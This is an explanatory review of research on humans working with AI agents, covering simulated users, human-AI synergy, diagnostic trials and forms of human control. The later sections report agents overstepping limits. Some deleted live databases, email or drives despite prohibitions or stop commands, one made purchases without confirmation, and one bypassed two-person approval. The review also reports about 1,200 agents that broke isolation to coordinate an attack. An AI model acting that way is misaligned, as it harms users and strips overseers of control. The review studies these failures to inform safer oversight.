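The cleanest comparisons rely on simulated users, so it matters how closely these resemble real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 simulated users, keeping the agent the same, on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. HAS-Bench took its retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ-bench's successor.

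The simulated users were too easy to work with, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. They tended to give all their information at once and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas a person might have complained. On a scale from 0 to 100 for similarity to real users, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulated users based on more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

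Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with each simulated user to its rate with people. The average gap was about 10 points when GPT-4o played the user and 17 when GPT-5.1 did. The gap between different groups of people was 8 points, so some of the difference between simulated users and people is ordinary variation between people.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that simulated the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Agents scored lower with simulated users than with people on hard tasks, and higher on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

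In HAS-Bench, an overly cooperative simulated user inflates the measured gain from human help, because it raises the agent's score with help but not its score alone. Wu and colleagues repeated 60 of the tasks with other models as the simulated user to test how much their results depended on that choice. GPT-4.1 solved 15.0 per cent of these tasks alone, 26.7 per cent with a user played by GPT-4.1, 30.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 33.3 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini and 40.0 per cent with DeepSeek-V3. Claude Sonnet 4, tested as the agent with two simulated users, also did better with each than alone. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that their main results, which used the GPT-4.1 user, are conservative.

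This makes it less likely that the gain comes from a quirk of one model. But the size of the effect remains uncertain, because the highest and lowest results with a user are 13.3 points apart, more than the 11.7-point gain with the default user. The four simulated users are also all language models and may share the same unrealistic patience. People reviewed 79 of the benchmark's scenarios and passed 91 per cent of them, but they checked the tasks, not the simulated user's behaviour. Wu and colleagues also describe a plan for people to check 600 of the LLM judge's decisions, but report no results.

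A simulated user can also make teams look worse than they are. Shao and colleagues tested agents built on four models on their three tasks, with a limit of 30 steps and GPT-4o playing a user who had private information, such as a budget limit. In 9 of the 12 combinations of task and model, their more advanced collaborative agent delivered a finished result less often than the autonomous one. For travel plans with GPT-4o, the collaborative agent finished 73.5 per cent of the time and the autonomous agent 87.3 per cent. The agents often ignored the user's messages or repeated their own actions. Teams with real people finished every task, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the participants' determination.

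The simulated teams also produced better work, but the scores covered only the results they delivered. If an unfinished task counts as zero, the collaborative agent's average is higher in only 5 of the 12 combinations, and in none of the four for data analysis. Annotators who compared a simulated session with a real one correctly identified the simulated one only 57 per cent of the time. Simulated users can evidently pass for people in a transcript and still lead to different results from those with real users.

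### Information, a second opinion or a person?

The 8.4-point gain is an average over tasks selected because they need a person. Wu and colleagues used LLM reviewers to exclude any scenario that an autonomous agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete in the same way. The gain would probably be smaller across everything people ask agents to do.

Wu and colleagues can fairly reply that real requests often leave out things the agent needs. They kept a problem pattern only if it appeared in several independent earlier studies, and they adapted existing tasks instead of inventing new ones. How much the selection matters depends on how common such tasks are. Suppose a third of a company's coding tasks resemble those in HAS-Bench, and a person raises success on them by 13 points. On the other two thirds, the agent has all it needs and solves 80 per cent alone. If the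 person fixes 10 per cent of the agent's failures on these tasks but turns 5 per cent of its successes into failures, success falls by 2 points ($0.2 \times 0.10 - 0.8 \times 0.05 = -0.02$). The gain across all the tasks is then only 3 points.

A fairer test of collaboration would include an agent that has all the user's information from the start. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this in their software tasks, and agents with full details did better than agents that had to ask for them. HAS-Bench and Collaborative Gym have no such condition, so their results don't separate the benefit of getting missing information from the benefit of having someone to work with. This problem is most serious in the customer-service domains, where the agent needs a lot of information that only the user has. It is less serious in coding, where all the models except Llama still gained from human help, although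 some of those tasks also depend on hidden information.

Another missing comparison, with a reviewing model that lacks the user's private information, would show how much of the benefit comes from that information and how much from a second reading. In HAS-Bench, the "person" who reviewed GPT-4.1's work was another copy of GPT-4.1. Some of the tasks rescued by feedback may show only that a second reading catches mistakes, and a developer could arrange that without involving a person. The Magentic-UI experiment raises the same doubt because a stronger model played the user.

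None of these studies accounts for the person's time. Wu and colleagues count turns, tokens and the user's share of the steps, but their user is simulated, so these counts don't show how long a person would spend. Suppose that helping GPT-4.1 takes five minutes of a person's time on each of the 115 coding tasks. The total is 575 minutes for 15 additional solved tasks, or about 38 minutes each. That is worthwhile if a developer would need a day to finish a failed task, but not if they could do it in half an hour. If the agent could tell in advance which 70 tasks it would fail, and involved the person only in those, it would still solve 24 of them with help, at about 15 minutes of the person's time each, and would avoid the 9 failures that help causes on tasks it can solve alone.

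## Does the team do better than the better of its two members?

HAS-Bench measures its gains by comparing a team with the agent alone, not with the person alone. A developer who spends five minutes helping an agent fix a bug might have fixed it alone in four. To show that the team does better than either member alone, an experiment also has to measure what the person can do without the agent.

### Augmentation and synergy

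Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate two results that people often confuse. Let $H$ be the performance of the person alone, $A$ that of the AI alone, and $T$ that of the team. The team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone:

$$T > H.$$

It achieves synergy if it does better than both:

$$T > \max(H, A).$$

Suppose a person solves 60 per cent of a set of problems, an AI solves 80 per cent, and the two together solve 75 per cent. The AI has augmented the person by 15 points, but there is no synergy, because the team does worse than the AI alone. Anyone free to choose would do better to use only the AI, which would solve another 5 per cent of the problems and save the person's time.

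Augmentation is the right test when the AI alone isn't an option, for example because the law requires a doctor or a judge to make the decision. A claim that people and AI have complementary strengths requires evidence of synergy, because augmentation also occurs when the AI is better at everything and the person copies some of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that synergy requires the person to be better at some parts of the task and the AI at others, and the team to be good at giving each part to whichever does it better. Zou and colleagues are claiming synergy when they describe an "equal partnership" as outperforming either party alone.

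### How a team can lose to its better member

Suppose an AI and a person judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a hotel review is fake. The AI gets 90 right and the person gets 80. They agree on 80 cases and are right in 75 of them. They disagree on the other 20, and since there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time. The AI is right in 15 of these cases and the person in 5.

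The team's score is therefore 75 plus the number of disagreements it settles correctly.

| How the team settles the 20 disagreements | Settled correctly | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the person's answer | 5 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 on average | 85 |
| Always takes the AI's answer | 15 | 90 |
| Always picks the right answer | 20 | 95 |

The coin toss beats the person by 5 points, so a study that tested only for augmentation would count it as a success, even though nobody used any judgement. To beat the AI, the team has to settle more than 15 of the 20 disagreements correctly. For example, a person who wrongly overrules the AI three times has to overrule it correctly in at least four of the five disagreements where it is wrong. Even a perfect judge can't get past 95, because comparing the two answers doesn't help with the five cases that both got wrong.

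Now suppose that the person gets 90 right and the AI gets 80. A person who ignores the AI still scores 90, which matches the better member. They score higher if they sometimes let the AI change their mind and it corrects more answers than it spoils. When the AI is the stronger member, a person who ignores it scores 10 points below the better member. If the person makes the final decision, synergy should therefore be easier to find on tasks where the person is better than the AI.

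### Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for synergy in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers. These reported 106 experiments, which produced 370 comparisons because many tested several arrangements or used several measures. Most of the AI systems did tasks such as classifying images or predicting outcomes, rather than generating text or other content.

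The experiments measured performance on different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On average, the experiments found augmentation, meaning that teams did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size puts the average person working with AI above about 74 per cent of people working without it. The experiments did not find synergy on average, because teams did worse than whichever member was better alone (g = −0.23).

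On average, the team did better than the AI alone by a g of 0.30, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.03 to 0.62, includes zero. This average is of little use for predicting what happens when someone joins a capable AI, because it combines two very different situations. In the 121 comparisons where the person alone was better than the AI alone, the team beat the AI by 2.20. In the other 249, where the AI alone was better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.53.

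Who was better alone also made a large difference to synergy. Where the person was better, the team beat both members, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI, with a g of −0.54. An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, found both results with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
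|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI has got it wrong. Someone who can recognise a bird can see when the AI has misnamed it, but people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling the AI. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so some of the difference could come from people sticking to their own answers, which hurts performance more when the AI is better.

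The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. Teams did worse than their better member on decision tasks, where people chose from a set of options or gave a number ($g = -0.27$). They did better than that member on creative tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image ($g = 0.19$), but this gain was not distinguishable from zero, and only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creative tasks.

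The results varied widely around these averages. The team scored higher than both members in 140 (44 per cent) of the 315 comparisons that measured decision accuracy, so synergy was fairly common even though the average was negative. The test is also slightly too strict when the two members perform about equally well, because its baseline is the higher of their measured scores, which tends to be inflated by luck.

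### Experiments with generative AI

Later studies used more promising technology. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the average g for synergy rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. Generative AI also seemed well suited to the creative tasks on which teams had done best.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to do most of the work. One agent follows citations to and from papers already in the collection, and had found 15,495 records by late October 2026. A second reads titles and abstracts, and passed 2,403 papers. A third reads the full text, decides whether the paper qualifies, and extracts the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants; it accepted 420 papers. The system repeats this cycle on a schedule, so its results change as researchers publish new experiments.

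The two collections hardly overlap, but their main results are similar. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Number of comparisons | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with the better member | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
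| Number of comparisons | 370 | 171 |

The newer analysis made far fewer comparisons for synergy than for augmentation. Unlike the earlier analysis, it accepted experiments that hadn't measured the AI alone, and these were the majority. Only 54 of the 451 experiments had the data needed to test for synergy, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. Removing eight of the 54 as outliers shrank the loss to −0.20, but it remained statistically significant.

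The augmentation figure may be too high. In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when researchers publish small studies mainly if they find a benefit. Neither analysis found clear signs of this bias for synergy, and any such bias would make teams look better than they are.

Agents can also misread papers, and a mistake at an early stage affects everything after it. A second AI model from a different company checked the decisions on 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions after full-text review, where the disagreements arose because it couldn't open some of the papers. At the extraction stage, it found no wrong average, standard deviation or number of participants. With a sample of only 30, up to about 10 per cent of papers could still contain errors, and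 two models can make the same mistake. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but they call this a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

The agreement between the two analyses is reassuring because people extracted the data for the first one. Together they make it unlikely that working with AI reliably produces synergy. They can't show that a particular team will fail to achieve it, since in both analyses chance differences between samples explain less than 10 per cent of the variation in results.

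### Doctors with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a well-known medical trial, did not find even augmentation, where the team does better than the human alone. The trial gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored all of these parts.

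The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases without a doctor, its median score was 92 per cent.

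The doctors had access to a system that could outscore them by a wide margin, but it barely helped them. One possible reason is that the researchers had refined the prompt for the GPT-4 runs over several rounds, while the doctors wrote their own and many had little experience with chatbots. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because most of the points rewarded a thorough written analysis and only two were for the correct final diagnosis. Another proposed explanation is that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The review notes that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

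Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve the collaboration by giving it more structure. They reused cases and scoring from the earlier trial, with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. The doctors only had to paste in the case. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, then received the AI's analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with their own, and could revise their answers.

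Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent on average. Those who saw it second scored 82 per cent, up from 75 per cent before they saw it. The structured process therefore achieved augmentation, which simple access to GPT-4 had not, but it did not achieve synergy. The AI alone scored 90 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 87 per cent according to its results, although neither group of doctors scored significantly lower.

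In the second group, the researchers also compared each doctor's final diagnosis and next steps before and after the AI's analysis. The score for these parts rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. So doctors accepted good advice more often than bad, although some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but it appeared from the transcripts that it didn't always do so. When an AI adopts the doctor's mistakes, the two disagree less often and share more errors, like the five cases in the earlier example that comparing answers could not catch.

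In another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors described how they would manage patients in cases with no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Whether AI helps a doctor seems to depend on the task and on how the doctor uses it. All of these trials used written cases that clinicians had already prepared, so none tested whether an AI could interview a patient or decide which facts mattered. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a doctor.

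### Dividing the work

In the medical trials, the doctor and the AI answered the same questions, and the doctor had to decide whose answer to trust. A team can avoid much of this problem by giving its members different parts of the job. In Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis, only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance.

In the first, by Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and told the AI how to treat particular features of the data. The AI then made the assessment, whereas usually the AI advises and the person decides. The combination was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for therapists alone and 87 per cent for the AI alone.

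Hemmer and colleagues (2023) trained a model to classify images and to estimate how well a person would classify them. The model classified the images on which its estimated accuracy was higher than the person's, and the person classified the rest. Together they reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for the AI alone. Only one member classified each image, so there were no disagreements to settle.

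The third experiment shows that dividing the work doesn't help if the weaker member does the main part. Lai and colleagues (2022) had an AI draft summaries of online posts and asked people to edit them. On a seven-point scale, the edited summaries scored 5.5, better than the AI's unedited drafts (4.7) but worse than summaries people wrote from scratch (5.8).

These three experiments produced only four comparisons. Their average g for synergy was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result was inconclusive. The 2026 analysis found stronger evidence, with more augmentation ($p = 0.005$) and more synergy ($p = 0.031$) in experiments that divided the work than in those that didn't. Here $p$ is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if dividing the work had no effect.

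Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory. They tested each feature of the experiments separately and didn't adjust for the number of tests. Among 20 features with no effect, on average one will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that split naturally into parts. The two meta-analyses also disagree about AI explanations, which made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with greater augmentation in 2026. The effect of division of labour is more credible than most, because there is a clear reason to expect it and two of the three early experiments achieved synergy with it. To confirm the effect, researchers would need to assign teams at random to divided or shared work on the same task.

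### Working with an agent that acts

Most of these experiments tested AI as an adviser. In a human-agent system, the agent often does the work and the person advises or approves. Losses caused by people mishandling AI advice may not carry over to such systems.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, first released in 2025 and revised in October 2026, Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, choose pictures and generate new ones. It could do everything its human partner could except submit the finished advertisement.

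People working with an agent each produced 50 per cent more advertisements than people working in pairs. The study's totals imply about 5.8 per person with an agent and 3.8 per person in a pair. A pair of people produced more in total, about 7.7, but used twice as much human time. Other people rated the agent teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than the human pairs' text, and their images 0.14 points lower. The agent teams' advertisements also had more similar text.

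Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did equally well in clicks, cost per click and the time readers spent on the report. Ju and Aral estimate that the better text raised the click rate by about 1 per cent, too little to produce a detectable difference overall.

Ju and Aral recommend that such teams give the writing to the agent and leave the choice of images to people. In their study, people paired with an agent made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text than people in human pairs, and left 58 per cent of the writing to their partner rather than 50 per cent. Those who left more of the text to the agent received higher ratings for it, but not significantly higher ratings for their images. Ju and Aral didn't test the division of work they recommend. People also chose how much to delegate,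 so those who delegated more may have differed in other ways.

The study compares human and agent partners but didn't test people or agents working alone, so it can't show either augmentation or synergy. Some of the 50 per cent gain may come from the time that two people spend talking to each other, in which case a person working alone might have matched the agent teams. The experiment took place in October 2024, so the agent's weakness with images may not apply to later models.

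### What the averages leave out

Synergy can be tested only when the person and the AI can each attempt the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their first analysis therefore excludes tasks that the two can only do together. It also provides little evidence about cases where one of them lacks something essential, as the agent did in the rebooking example. The negative averages are evidence against assuming that a second judge will improve a decision the first can already make well, but not against asking the traveller.

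In the rebooking example, the traveller alone is harder to beat than the agent alone, because the traveller could probably change the flight on the airline's website. The team and the traveller alone would both end up with the right booking, so a test of accuracy would show no synergy. The team could still be the better choice if answering three questions takes the traveller two minutes and using the website takes fifteen. Some experiments in the meta-analyses measure speed, but an average that mixes speed with accuracy and quality can't show whether a given time saving is worth a given loss in accuracy.

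A team can also be safer than an AI alone even if its average performance is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in work such as reading medical scans, a few errors can do far more harm than all the others, and people may be worth including if they prevent those errors. Suppose that an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a team gets 88, so the team fails the test for synergy. If two of the AI's ten mistakes would have killed a patient, and the person catches both while adding four minor ones, a hospital should still prefer the team.

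## How does human control work, and does it make agents safer?

A person needs some power over what an agent does to prevent its worst mistakes. This control takes five main forms, which differ in when the person acts and what happens if they do nothing.

| Form of control | When the person acts | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Before the task, by choosing which tools, files and accounts the agent can use | The limits still apply |
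| Approval gate | Just before an action | The action doesn't happen |
| Veto | After the agent announces an action and before it acts | The action goes ahead |
| Interruption | While the agent is working | The agent carries on |
| Takeover | At a step the agent can't or shouldn't do, or once something has gone wrong | The agent waits if it has handed over the step, and otherwise carries on |

### Five forms of control

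Limited permissions are the only form of human control that works when nobody is watching. An airline could give its rebooking agent an account that can change only the current traveller's booking, so no mistake by the agent could affect anyone else's. But someone has to foresee what the agent might do and set the limits correctly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent had used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete data.

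Software must also enforce the limits set on an agent. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after the founder had told it to make no changes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition in its instructions against everything else it has read, so it may not obey. The agent could not have deleted the database if its account had lacked permission to do so.

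At an approval gate, the person can approve a single action or a whole task. Approving the whole task takes less time, but it covers steps the person hasn't seen.

When a user has a veto, the agent treats silence as permission rather than refusal. For example, the rebooking agent might tell the traveller that it will change the flight in ten minutes unless they object. The traveller does not have to reply if they agree, but if they are in a meeting, they may miss the message and the agent will change the flight anyway. Vetoes therefore suit actions that are easy to undo.

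Interruption works only if the order to stop reaches the agent and takes effect in time. A director of alignment at Meta, whose field is making AI behave as people intend, watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting her email. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept going until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do harm. For example, if an agent changing a traveller's flight is stopped after cancelling the old booking but before making the new one, the traveller is left without a flight.

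In a takeover, the person does the step instead of the agent. This is straightforward when the agent hands over at a planned point, such as a login. It is much harder in an emergency, when the person must first work out what has happened, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to.

### Which actions need a gate?

If a developer lets an agent decide when to ask for approval, the agent may confidently act on a wrong assumption without asking, as GPT models did in HiL-Bench. Developers can usefully add approval steps where an agent is unsure, but its confidence is a poor reason to remove existing ones.

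A gate that depends on the type of action doesn't have this weakness. The developer can use the agent's past error rate on such actions instead of its confidence in the current one. Let $\bar{p}$ be the share of these actions that are mistakes, $d$ the share of mistakes that the person would catch, $L$ the loss from a mistake and $c$ the cost of one approval. The gate is worthwhile when

$$\bar{p}\,d\,L > c.$$

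Suppose one in 100 of an agent's deletions is a mistake, and approving a deletion takes half a minute. If the person catches every mistake, requiring approval saves time overall when a wrong deletion would waste more than 50 minutes. If the person catches only half of them, the break-even point rises to 100 minutes.

The loss from an agent's mistake depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. Restoring a file from the recycle bin takes a minute, so requiring approval for that kind of deletion would waste time. But when a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, it deleted an entire section of the hard drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. Requiring approval for permanent deletions would have let the user see the command before it ran, however sure the agent was.

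Developers can also make mistakes less harmful by changing what the agent can do. An agent that can only move files to the recycle bin needs fewer approval gates than one that can erase them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that an undo button can't help if the action has destroyed what recovery requires. Mistakes sometimes also harm people other than the user. While trying out a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

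An action's reversibility and severity are separate, so a sensible rule for human control considers both. Nobody can unsend a slightly clumsy email, but it rarely does much damage. A wrong price in an online shop is easy to correct, but it can cost a lot of money in the meantime.

Wu and colleagues built similar criteria into HAS-Bench to assess whether agents ask for approval at the right times. An LLM judge gives each request 0, 1 or 2 points based on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, how clear the user's wishes are, and whether privacy or company policy is involved. A request loses points if the user has already authorised the wider task. The researchers then convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

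In the coding tasks, GPT-4.1's requests for approval scored an average of only 0.15 when it and the user were equal partners, and 0.17 when the user also volunteered information. The LLM judge evidently rated most of them as unnecessary. GPT-4.1 never asked for approval in the research tasks. The scores come from only one judge, but they suggest that an agent can exhaust a person's patience with trivial requests when it chooses what to ask about.

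A fixed list of actions that need human approval doesn't account for context, since the same tool may delete a temporary file or a customer database. Developers can combine a fixed list with a model's judgment, as Magentic-UI does, by always requiring approval for certain actions and letting a model decide which others need it.

### Gates in browser and coding agents

Commercial agents use similar rules. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the risks and safeguards of Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as placing an order or sending an email. Operator also hands control to the user to enter passwords, and it pauses on sensitive sites, such as email services, if the user stops watching.

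These rules depend on the consequences of an action, but the agent has to recognise when the confirmation rule applies. A journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card without asking. Without access to the card, it could have listed options but not bought the eggs.

Coding agents often have permission settings that work outside the model. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, lets users specify which commands may run without approval, which need approval and which may never run. A prohibition overrides a permission. The program checks these rules before it executes a command, so they apply regardless of the model's confidence. However, users can choose a mode that skips the approval prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage.

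### What HAS-Bench measured

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of control on 35 HAS-Bench tasks involving actions that are sensitive, costly or hard to reverse. Each domain has a list of protected actions that require a person's approval. The safety rate is the share of tasks in which the agent carried out no protected action without approval. A program calculates this from the list and the log of approvals, so the rate doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

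On average, the safety rate was 26.9 percentage points higher in an equal partnership than in autonomous runs. It rose for all five models, even Llama-3.1-8B, which solved no more tasks with a user than without one. Users can therefore restrain an agent that is too weak to benefit from their help.

Part of the gain comes from how the safety test is set up. In an autonomous run, the agent cannot request approval, so it fails the test if it takes any protected action, even one the user would have agreed to.

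The table shows the results on these tasks from the GPT-4.1 runs that limited the kind of human input. The task score runs from 0 to 100 and includes partial credit.

| Human input available | Safety rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification only | 51% | 42.2 |
| Feedback only | 54% | 44.9 |
| Control only | 100% | 38.6 |
| All three | 97% | 47.4 |

With 35 tasks, the results for clarification and feedback differ by one task, as do those for control alone and all three channels. Wu and colleagues conclude that neither clarification nor feedback can replace explicit authorisation, but in this test that is true almost by definition. Without the control channel, nobody could give an approval that counted, so the figures of 51 and 54 per cent measure only how often the agent held back from protected actions.

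The result for control alone is more informative because the agent could have ignored the approval process and didn't. When all three channels were available, it apparently ignored the process once, which suggests that the gate didn't block every protected action. If the software had enforced the gate, the score would have been 100 per cent regardless of the agent's behaviour.

Control alone also produced the lowest task score. An agent that does nothing gets a perfect safety rate, so a high rate can partly reflect unfinished work. With control and clarification but no feedback, the task score rose to 48.1, the highest of any combination the researchers tried. This makes sense, because permission to change a booking is of little use if the agent hasn't been told which flight the traveller wants.

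The safety rate doesn't measure whether the approvals were wise. A task counts as safe even if the traveller authorises a change to the wrong cabin, or if the agent does harm through an action that isn't on the protected list. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an approval process can prevent unauthorised actions, but its ability to prevent harmful ones depends on what is on the list and how carefully people read the requests.

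### When control comes too late or has no effect

Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 publicly documented incidents of agents failing outside the laboratory, drawn from two databases and dating from 2016 to 2026. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can count under several. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot as well as LLM agents that use tools.

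They also classified each incident by how much the system did between points of human involvement. In 453 incidents, the person took part in each of the system's contributions (low autonomy). In the other 242, the system took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or observed (high autonomy). Four of the 12 kinds of failure concern control directly.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
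|---|---|---|---|
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The problem was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and it didn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could properly undo or repair the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Lack of time was a factor in 22 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents and only 1 per cent of the others. The researchers draw no conclusion about how common each failure is in practice, because the databases contain only what people noticed and reported. Still, one would expect this difference when a system takes many steps before returning to the user. In some cases, nobody had a chance to step in. For example, someone used a request that looked like routine administration to trick a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. The export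 did not require approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

In some of the 42 incidents where an attempt to stop or hand over failed, the system carried on despite clear objections. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that it kept making sexual advances after they rejected them, and that the advances sometimes increased. An Australian telecoms company's software kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to stop it, at considerable cost. More than half of the 42 incidents involved systems with low autonomy, so the systems' speed can't fully explain the failures. When a user objects in a chat, the model receives the objection as more text to respond to, so a reliable stop command has to work on the program that runs the model.

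Often the control that finally worked came from outside the system. When a German man's Alexa speaker started playing loud music at two in the morning, he was away from home and couldn't turn it off from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it. Companies have also used blunt remedies. Figma switched off a whole design feature after it repeatedly produced copies of Apple's weather app, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after it declared its love for a journalist in one session. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that users need more options between letting the agent continue and shutting it down.

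Approval gates can fail in several ways. The agent may bypass the gate, there may be no gate before the one action that matters, or people may start approving requests without reading them. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) assigned a bug to the company's Kiro coding agent. Kiro inherited the engineer's access rights, which let it bypass the usual requirement for two people to approve a change to a live system. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and an AWS service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. AWS had designed the approval requirement for people and had not adapted it to an agent acting with a person's permissions.

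These incidents are good evidence of how control can fail, but not of how often it succeeds, because when a gate stops a disastrous command, there is no incident to report. The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked a random sample of the database records that their search had passed over and found that 8 per cent were relevant, which implies that they missed roughly 230 incidents.

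For the same reason, we should be careful with their broader claim that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than whether one occurs. They found all 12 kinds of failure at both levels of autonomy, but that doesn't show that failures are equally frequent or harmful at both. They also developed the 12 categories from a collection in which most incidents involved low autonomy, and they acknowledge that this may be partly why the high-autonomy incidents needed no new categories. Putting an agent under closer control could still greatly reduce the harm it does.

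### Supervising 1,200 agents at once

The forms of control described so far are easiest to imagine with one person and one agent. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test began to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

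That averages about ten messages a minute, day and night. Reading them all at 15 seconds each would take a person more than seven 40-hour weeks. The messages were only part of the record, because each agent also produced a very long transcript of its actions and reasoning.

Even the investigators, who worked after the event and with OpenAI's help, could not read everything. Two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which was so much text that they had to delegate much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. They also had difficulty understanding the messages. At first they thought a recurring term referred to a phase of the agents' project, and they learned only on their third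 visit that it was an agent's name.

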